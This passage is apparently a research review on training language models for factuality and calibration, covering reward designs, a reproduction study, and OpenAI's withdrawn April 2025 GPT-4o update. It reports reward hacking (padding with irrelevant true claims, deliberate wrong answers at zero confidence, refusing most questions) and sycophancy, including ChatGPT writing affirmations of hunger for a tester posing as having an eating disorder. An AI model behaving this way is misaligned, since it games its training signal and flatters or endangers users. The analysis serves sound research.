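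The last part is meant to stop a model from earning full reward for a right answer reached through invented facts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes a similar check on each sentence of the reasoning.

If a model has a probability p of being right, the answer part of KnowRL's reward averages 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1. Refusing scores 1, so the model should answer only when p is above two thirds. A penalty of L = 2 in Kalai and colleagues' proposed scheme creates the same incentive. On 300 SimpleQA questions, training reduced one small model's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised its refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. Right answers stayed at 1.7%, or five questions, so the whole improvement came from refusing more often.

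Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, apply reinforcement learning to long answers. Amatya and colleagues call their method FactGRPO. Its reward is

S/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·J,

or −1 if the output has the wrong format. The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. J is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues needed the last term because models found ways to raise the score without answering better. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law.

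Training with the first term alone raised the average precision of Llama-3.1-8B on six test sets from 45.0% to 69.7%, but the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term raised precision to 74.5% and lowered that win rate to 36.9%. The main model, trained with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, reached a precision of 68.1% and a win rate of 54.4%, and wrote 23% more supported claims than the original.

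Even with λ at 0, the reward favours longer answers. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 earns 8/11 = 0.727, while one with 24 out of 30 earns 24/31 = 0.774, though both have 80% precision. Adding true but irrelevant claims raises the reward even more. With ten of them added, the shorter answer has 18 supported claims out of 20 and earns 18/21 = 0.857. This is a gain of 0.13, while a poor verdict from the judge can lower the reward by at most 0.1.

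In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tell the model in words what it probably knows. They sample six answers to each training question. The model "has knowledge" if at least one answer is right, and it is "honest" if all six have the same meaning, so six identical wrong answers count as honest. These two labels give four possible states, and the prompt includes the model's state for that question. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus 2, 1, −1 or −2 depending on the state. After this training, another model consults Wikipedia and corrects the answer.

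In the formula as Dong and colleagues write it, the state depends on the question, not the particular answer. It therefore doesn't change which answer to a given question earns the most, and the formula doesn't specifically reward refusals. Their results also suggest that the reward matters little. On questions that Llama-3-8B was judged to know, ordinary supervised fine-tuning averaged 61.5% correct across three test sets. Supervised fine-tuning with the states in the prompt reached 72.3%, and the full method reached 74.3%.

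### The reproduction of October 2026

Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in something close to its original setting. Results differed by method:

- **FLAME** again improved biographies over standard training, by 2.6 points instead of 5.6, but a judge preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time.
- **FactAlign**'s released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points of F1@100. A model they trained themselves, without the general-purpose data in the original recipe, lost 2.6 points.
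- **KnowRL**'s released model scored higher on SimpleQA, as published, because the score leaves out refusals. It refused 93% of 500 questions, up from 10%, and its right answers fell from nine to two.
- **FactGRPO** gained 1.1 points of precision on biographies and 2.8 on general factual requests, where Chen and colleagues had reported about 21 and 20.
- **FAITH**'s reinforcement learning stage added 0.3 points instead of 1.2. The model essentially never refused, although it had marked between 17% and 56% of the questions in each test set as unknown.

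They then used each of the five methods to train the same assistant model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and ran the resulting models on the same four tests: 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all of TruthfulQA, 495 requests for a biography, and 253 factual requests from a set called Alpaca-Fact. GPT-4o graded the short answers and VeriScore the long ones. The last two columns of the table give precision before and after a language model removed claims that were irrelevant to the request.

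| Model | SimpleQA: right, declined | TruthfulQA: right | Biographies: precision | Alpaca-Fact: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 3.4%, 81.2% | 41.6% | 35.1%, 28.3% | 61.8%, 49.1% |
| FLAME | 3.2%, 85.1% | 42.4% | 33.8%, 29.4% | 62.1%, 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 3.2%, 81.3% | 43.5% | 34.3%, 28.4% | 59.8%, 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 3.2%, 82.2% | 40.3% | 28.1%, 23.7% | 58.2%, 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2%, 41.4% | 23.1% | 34.2%, 30.1% | 62.4%, 47.1% |
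| FAITH | 4.9%, 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.4%, 37.2% | 10.1%, 9.7% |

No method was significantly better than the original Llama overall. On TruthfulQA, FAITH lost about 25 points and FactGRPO about 18, while the other three stayed within two points of the original. FactGRPO was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA because it answered far more often, but it also gave wrong answers to 53% of the questions, compared with 15% for the original.

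Two results on long answers were significantly better than the original, both on biographies after the relevance filter. FAITH had higher precision, but its biographies averaged about three words and 0.4 supported claims. FactGRPO raised F1@K from 0.325 to 0.342, but this small gain depends on K = 20 and is no longer significant at K = 23.

Most of the damage happens in the supervised stage, before any reward is used. FAITH's supervised examples are short answers to quiz-like questions, and after that stage alone the average biography had shrunk from 274 words to 3. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA had fallen to 23.6% by the same point. The later stage changed accuracy on the short questions by no more than 0.7 points in any of the methods. The complete recipes therefore do cause these losses, but the losses don't show that rewarding supported claims makes a model less truthful.

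### True claims that don't answer the question

When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, Amatya and colleagues' first FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. VeriScore accepted nearly all of these claims, and the factual part of the reward was 0.93 out of 1. That training run left out the reward's relevance term, but a second run with the full reward behaved much the same way.

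Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for every model that wrote at length. The original Llama, which had none of this training, lost 7 and 13 points. The drops reveal a fault in VeriScore, which counts irrelevant claims towards precision. Amatya and colleagues take the drops as evidence of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at the task. The reward clearly permits this, and Chen and colleagues had also seen it happen, but these short training runs don't show that the reward made irrelevant claims more common. Such claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest share among the trained models that wrote at length.

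### How strong the negative result is

Amatya and colleagues worked with one small model and trained each method once. They trained only adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, and left the model's original parameters unchanged. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and its average reward barely rose. They ran FAITH without its correction stage. They trained FLAME on text by Llama-2 70B instead of the model's own text, which goes against the main idea of the method. Under the reward used in FLAME, the original Llama's answers scored higher than those of the FLAME-trained model. When training fails to raise a method's own reward, the results are weak evidence about what would happen if it succeeded.

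Some of these gaps were hard to avoid, because the FLAME team had released no code and only one of the five groups had answered questions by the time of writing. The results are good evidence that the methods are fragile and that a developer with a modest budget shouldn't expect the published gains. They don't refute the 23-point gain that Chen and colleagues measured after a full training run. Chen and colleagues used separate versions of the checker for training and testing, but they didn't have people check the answers, which they estimated would cost about $4 per answer.

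Work by a competing group partly supports that gain. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own method. Averaged over five test sets, it raised the F1 score of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.0. But it raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B by less than 2 points and slightly lowered the scores of two smaller Qwen models. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the model. There was already reason to worry that it also depends on the type of question, because *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) had found that nearly all the preference-based methods it tested did poorly on data unlike their training data.

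In Luo and colleagues' own method, the model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and builds its answer mainly from the reliable steps. Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.8 with this method, and all the Qwen models they reported also improved. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, address the loss of detail. They sample eight answers from the base model, keep the claims that Wikipedia supports, and reward the trained model for including them. A separate reward model discourages other claims that are probably false. They trained all the weights of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and reported a better balance of precision and recall than with a FActScore reward, which raised precision but lowered recall. Automatic checkers measured the gains from both methods, and the reproduction covered neither method.

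### The checker as ground truth

All of these methods use a verdict as the ground truth instead of comparing claims directly with the world. That verdict depends on how a program splits the text, what a search returns and how a model interprets the results. Amatya and colleagues varied these parts while keeping the answers fixed. When they checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, the original Llama's precision fell from 35% to 14%. FLAME and FactGRPO, which had scored slightly below the original model, now scored above it, significantly so for FactGRPO. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and a true claim without support counts the same as a false one.

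Other parts of the evaluation also affect the scores. Two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. An answer with no claims gets a precision of zero, and leaving such answers out would raise FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact from 10% to 78%. On TruthfulQA, replacing GPT-4o with an open judge model changed up to a third of the grades, but FactGRPO and FAITH still showed large losses.

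Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched their judgement on 84% of those. Within that group, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so about a third of the rejected claims did have support in the search results. A model trained on such verdicts loses reward for some true statements, and it could earn more by keeping to facts that are easy to confirm online.

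## Rewarding honest confidence: reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Post-training often worsens a model's confidence calibration, so several research groups reward accurate confidence directly. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included calibration curves for multiple-choice exam questions. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training.

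### How post-training makes models overconfident

The same change appears in open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, the academic exam. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.13. Asking the questions in chat format raised ECE by almost 0.03 more.

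The chat format matters partly because models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each answer option in either the model's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely that option was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the option was in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. A user can therefore get a better estimate by pasting the model's answer into a new message as if it were the user's own.

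In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models and counted the wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The post-trained models gave 10 to 35 times as many of these as the base models. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768, although its total wrong answers grew by only 14%. A quarter of the post-trained version's near-certain answers were wrong, compared with 3% for the base model.

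Huang and colleagues then sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error. In 68.4% of cases, the post-trained models kept repeating the same false answer. Asking a question twice and comparing the answers, as Kalai and colleagues did in their case study, would miss many of these errors.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness has a similar effect. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained another copy of Qwen3-8B in this way on mathematics problems. On problems from the AIME, an American competition, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, measured from token probabilities. Over five mathematics tests its ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.25, but only because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. A version of the measure limited to overconfident answers rose from 0.31 to 0.36. (By the published formula this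 figure could not exceed the ECE, so they presumably averaged over the overconfident answers alone.)

The model's stated percentages also became less informative. A common measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and training lowered the model's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.53.

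A model earns the most reward by putting all its probability on one correct response, and nothing in the reward favours keeping some probability on alternatives. Training therefore makes the model nearly certain of its top answer, even on questions where that answer is wrong.

### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues, at MIT, call their solution reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses what might be wrong with its answer, and finally states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

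1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usual point for correctness minus the Brier penalty. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 0.6, it receives a reward of 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 1.0, it receives 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20.

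An answer with probability p of being right and stated confidence q receives an average reward of p² − (q − p)². Both parts of Damani and colleagues' theorem follow from this formula. For a given answer, the reward is highest when q equals p, so the model should report its true chance of success. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer that is most likely to be right. Moving from an answer with a 60% chance to one with a 70% chance raises the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.49.

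The second part is needed because a model could achieve perfect calibration by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. RLCR gives this strategy zero reward, which is less than the average reward for an honest attempt with any chance of success.

### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For comparison, they trained the same base model with a reward for correctness only. They also trained a classifier of the same size to predict whether that model's answers were right.

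The table shows results on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and averages over six other datasets that the models had not trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
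| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point, which is within the margin of error, and nearly eliminated calibration error. The model rewarded only for correctness stated close to 100% confidence in almost every answer, so its confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

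One SimpleQA question asks who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud. The correctness-only model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but it noted that the name was not well known in oceanography and stated 25% confidence. The method does not stop a model from inventing an answer, but the low confidence warns the user that the answer may be wrong.

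Most of the benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only for correctness to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR also improved calibration in two other small models, though Qwen3-8B's ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.23.

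The mathematics results were more mixed. After training on 15,000 problems, the RLCR model answered 72.7% of test problems correctly, with an ECE of 0.10. The model trained only for correctness answered 72.9% correctly, with an ECE of 0.26. The separate classifier also reached an ECE of 0.10, and it was better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The RLCR model's analyses of its mathematics were often generic. To improve them, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on 500 solutions with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This warm-up lowered the ECE to 0.08 on mathematics, and from 0.25 to 0.18 on other subjects. But accuracy on those other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the instructions telling it not to do this restored accuracy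 to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit rather than lost knowledge.

### Confidence across repeated answers

A model's confidence should also be consistent when it answers the same question several times. If it answers "Paris" with 70% confidence in one sample and "Lyon" with 60% in another, the two figures add up to 130%, even though only one answer can be right. Damani and colleagues checked for this inconsistency by averaging the confidence given to each distinct answer and seeing whether the averages added up to more than 100%.

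On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's confidence scores for contradictory answers added up to close to 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they added up to more than 100%, but the excess was smaller than for the model trained only on correctness. RLCR therefore reduces high confidence in contradictory answers but doesn't eliminate it. The model was more consistent when it assessed the same answer repeatedly, and its confidence usually varied little.

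These confidence scores can also improve accuracy. When Damani and colleagues sampled many answers and weighted each one by its stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than the one chosen by a simple majority vote.

### Rewards that pay for deliberate errors

Giving the Brier term too much weight can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. If the term is tripled, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reported honestly, earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.24 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. With the term multiplied by k, the deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the chance of being right is below 1 − 1/k, which is two thirds for a tripled term and one half for a doubled one.

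In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A reward cannot be exploited in this way if and only if it meets two conditions:

- There is a function w(c), never negative, such that f′(c) = (1 − c)·w(c) and g′(c) = −c·w(c).
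- As c approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition sets how fast the two rewards change as confidence rises. If the chance of being right is c, a small increase in stated confidence from c gains c·(1 − c)·w(c) from the cases where the answer is right and loses the same amount from the cases where it is wrong. Moving away from c therefore doesn't raise the expected reward. If w(c) is always positive, stating the true chance is the only way to maximise the expected reward. If w(c) is always zero, as it is when the reward ignores confidence, an honest statement earns no more than any other.

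The second condition removes the incentive for deliberate errors. RLCR meets it because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier term is tripled, the condition fails because a right answer at zero confidence earns −2, while a wrong one earns 0.

Tan and colleagues tested the doubled term on Qwen2.5-3B. On a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, accuracy on the hardest questions was 10%, compared with 21% after correctness-only training. On the easiest questions it was 53%, compared with 63%. This is expected, because giving up increases the reward only when the chance of success is low. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. It barely changed on an easier mathematics set, so training doesn't always lead a model to exploit the flaw in its reward.

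Log loss is riskier than the Brier score because its penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus for correctness can always outweigh it. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer plus the log score. If it has a 60% chance of being right and reports that honestly, it averages −0.07, which is less than the zero it would get for a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence. Damani and colleagues showed this problem with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next. The model trained with log loss gave an invalid answer at zero confidence almost every time. This made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy, while the RLCR model predicted 34% of draws correctly.

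On HotpotQA, however, their log-loss model did not collapse and answered 59.5% of questions correctly. Tan and colleagues later found the collapse on realistic data too. With log loss and a point for correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero on DeepMath and to 2% on the hardest questions in their modified HotpotQA. Reducing the weight of the log term to about a fifth prevented the collapse. At that weight, the theory guarantees safety only for confidences above 0.5%, so a developer can close the gap by not allowing lower ones.

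The conditions describe what a reward encourages, but they do not guarantee that training will go well. One reward that meets both conditions still reduced accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. Within the safe set, a developer can choose a reward that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, and models trained with such rewards tended to be less overconfident.

### Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning

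Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can decide whether to abstain. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour into Qwen3-4B. They first put a random confidence threshold in each mathematics problem and applied the matching penalty. The model learned to refuse more often, but its refusals hardly depended on the threshold. It refused some problems even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

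Their second design removes the threshold from the question. The model always answers and states its confidence, q, and a rule then hides any answer whose confidence is below the user's threshold, t. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a hidden one 2t − 1. Wu and colleagues set the reward to the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. This average is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. Training a model to abstain well at every threshold is therefore the same as training it to state honest confidence. Tan and colleagues proved a more general version, in which every reward that meets their conditions is a weighted average of this kind, plus constants.

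A third design takes the confidence from the critic, a network that some forms of reinforcement learning already use to predict the reward, so the model doesn't need to output a confidence score.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the model that stated its confidence had a calibration error of 0.18, compared with 0.56 after correctness-only training. (Wu and colleagues used a smoothed form of ECE that doesn't depend on bins.) Its accuracy was also slightly higher, at 39.5% against 36.1%. The critic's calibration error was lower, at 0.06. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, but its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.90 for the small model that stated its confidence.

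Less of this carried over to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the same model was right 5.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.46, a large improvement on 0.82 before training. Wu and colleagues describe this as comparable to Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is close to Gemini's 0.45 but well above Grok's 0.31, and still poor in absolute terms. The critic did worse, with an error of 0.67.

### Separating reasoning from confidence

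RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, so penalizing a poor confidence estimate also makes the reasoning before it less likely. Ma and colleagues argue that this harms learning. They show that when a model is overconfident, the changes that would raise its accuracy partly oppose those that would lower its calibration error. This is consistent with the theorem behind RLCR, which identifies the best possible policy but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

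Their method, DCPO, therefore applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. This removes the reward for answering wrongly on purpose. The confidence target combines whether this answer was right with the share of eight attempts at the same problem that were right. That share is a steadier signal than a single success or failure.

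Across five mathematics tests, DCPO answered 60.8% of problems correctly with an ECE of 0.13, compared with 56.5% and 0.14 for RLCR. Correctness-only training reached 60.4%, but only 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, so much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may come from that requirement. Damani and colleagues had tried a similar separation, starting from a finished correctness-only model, and found it worse than RLCR on both calibration and accuracy in unfamiliar subjects. The two groups used different models and tasks, so it remains unclear whether separation works better than RLCR.

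DCPO also has a weakness that RLCR lacks. Its penalty is the absolute difference between confidence and target, which is not a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues point out. Suppose the two parts of the target have equal weight, and a model solves a problem 60% of the time but cannot tell which attempts succeed. The target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. Stating 0.8 gives an average penalty of 0.20, while stating the true 0.6 gives 0.24. The reward would favour overconfidence in this case, although DCPO's measured results were good.

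*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two quantities separate by asking the model for two confidences. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this estimate with the share of attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right. If six of eight attempts succeed, the first estimate should be 75%, and the second should be higher for the correct answers and lower for the wrong ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced ECE on mathematics by 52.5% compared with the best single-confidence method, and accuracy was within 2.1 points of the highest.

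### Repair after reinforcement learning

Overconfidence from reinforcement learning can also be corrected afterwards. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, did this with Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. For open questions they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For multiple-choice questions they compared the probabilities of the options. They then used supervised fine-tuning, whose log loss favours accurate probabilities.

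Average ECE over seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88. Further reinforcement learning on the same data reduced ECE only to 0.135, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) to 0.117. For tasks that require a written solution, training on the model's own correct answers was important. Training on the original solutions to a set of school mathematics problems lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%.

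The repaired confidence also helped the model decide when to look something up. By searching only when confidence was low, the model gained 95% of the accuracy that constant searching would have added, with 58% of the searches. But Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven tasks, so the result doesn't show that the repair would work on other tasks. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

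Huang and colleagues changed DPO by limiting how far training can push the preferred and rejected answers apart. Mistral-7B trained this way made up to 35% fewer confident errors than with standard DPO, a modest gain given that post-training had multiplied such errors fourteenfold.

### Unfamiliar subjects, long answers and missing answer keys

RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets combines overconfidence on some with underconfidence on others. The model was overconfident on SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time with an ECE of 0.34, and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, where it was right 91% of the time with an ECE of 0.30. If all the error on each dataset was in one direction, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only 15 points when its accuracy differed by 79. The correctness-only model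 looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.09, but only because it was nearly certain of everything and the questions were easy. All the models in these experiments are small.

A long answer needs more than one confidence score. Wu and colleagues had their model attach a confidence to each step of its solution, although training could check only the final answer. They tried multiplying the step confidences to get a score for the whole solution. If a wrong solution has ten steps at 80% each, the product is 11%, which looks suitably low even though every step is overconfident. Using the lowest step confidence instead forces the model to identify a weak step. This raised AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79, with GPT-5 judging which steps were right, but the calibration error remained at 0.26. The approach also depends on a final answer that training can check, which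 a biography doesn't have.

Even for short answers, the reward depends on how the checker grades them. One question in Damani and colleagues' data is about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence, which counts as wrong because the checker requires an exact match. The model is therefore partly learning to predict whether its wording will match the reference answer. If a checker wrongly rejected a tenth of all right answers, a model that was always right would get the highest reward by stating 90% confidence.

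Tan and colleagues list partly correct answers as a problem for future work. They also leave open what a model should do when a question lacks necessary information. It could answer "not enough information" with full confidence, or guess with almost no confidence.

Requests for advice or an essay usually have no recorded correct answer, so a developer cannot calculate 1[correct]. Developers often use a model of raters' preferences to set the reward instead, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such models often give higher rewards to confident responses, whether or not they are right.

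## User approval as the target: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI used these votes as an extra reward in training an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or praises a user it should correct.

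### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines, and whether users like it. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

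OpenAI's two accounts don't give the weights of the signals or report a test that removed one change at a time, so the role of the votes is the company's judgement, not a measured effect. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought it risky to include thumbs-up data at all and believed this was the first time OpenAI had added such a reward. But the company's first account describes votes as a normal part of its training, so what was new may have been how it used them.

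Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both measured immediate approval.

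OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the company had announced changes to memory and to skills in science and mathematics. Users soon complained about flattery, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. Some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

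OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

### How a reward model learns to favour agreement

OpenAI has not explained how it turned votes into a reward. The usual method is to fit a reward model to raters' choices between pairs of answers. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and under the Bradley–Terry formula

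P(a is preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Equal scores mean that raters split evenly between a and b, and a score 1 point higher for a means that 73% prefer a. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. With enough data, the difference r(a) − r(b) becomes ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of raters who prefer a. The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy affects the score only through its effect on raters' choices.

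Suppose a user says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the mistake, the agreeing answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out what happens when a developer trains a model on such scores. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the Great Wall example, this multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^β. If the model originally agreed 30% of the time, the results are as follows.

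| β | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

A 60–40 split among raters can therefore produce a model that almost always agrees, whereas a model that matched the raters would agree 60% of the time. The same process amplifies a preference for truth. If 40% of raters preferred agreement, the model would agree 5% of the time at β = 5.

Adding a reward signal can also undo the effect of an existing one. Suppose another reward scores the correction 0.3 higher than agreement. With that reward alone and β = 5, the model agrees 9% of the time. When the raters' scores are added at equal weight, agreement has a net lead of 0.11, and the model agrees 42% of the time. OpenAI described this kind of shift.

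Average scores reliably predict the effect of training only when training is gentle. Suppose the model has four equally likely ways of agreeing. Three of them beat the correction in 60% of comparisons, and the fourth, crude flattery, beats it in only 10%. The average score for agreement is then 0.25 below the score for the correction, and very gentle training makes agreement slightly rarer. But with stronger training, at β = 5, the share of replies that agree rises from 30% to 71%, because training favours the three versions that raters prefer to the correction.

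Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with the user above correct information. They used factual prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the language model's first reply, and generated 64 replies of each kind for every prompt. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Generating more candidate replies and keeping the one with the highest score made sycophancy more common on these prompts and rarer on the others.

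They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception. This is the case with thumbs-up votes in ChatGPT, where the user who states a belief also judges the reply.

### How much people prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

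They then looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from raters. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred, and no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

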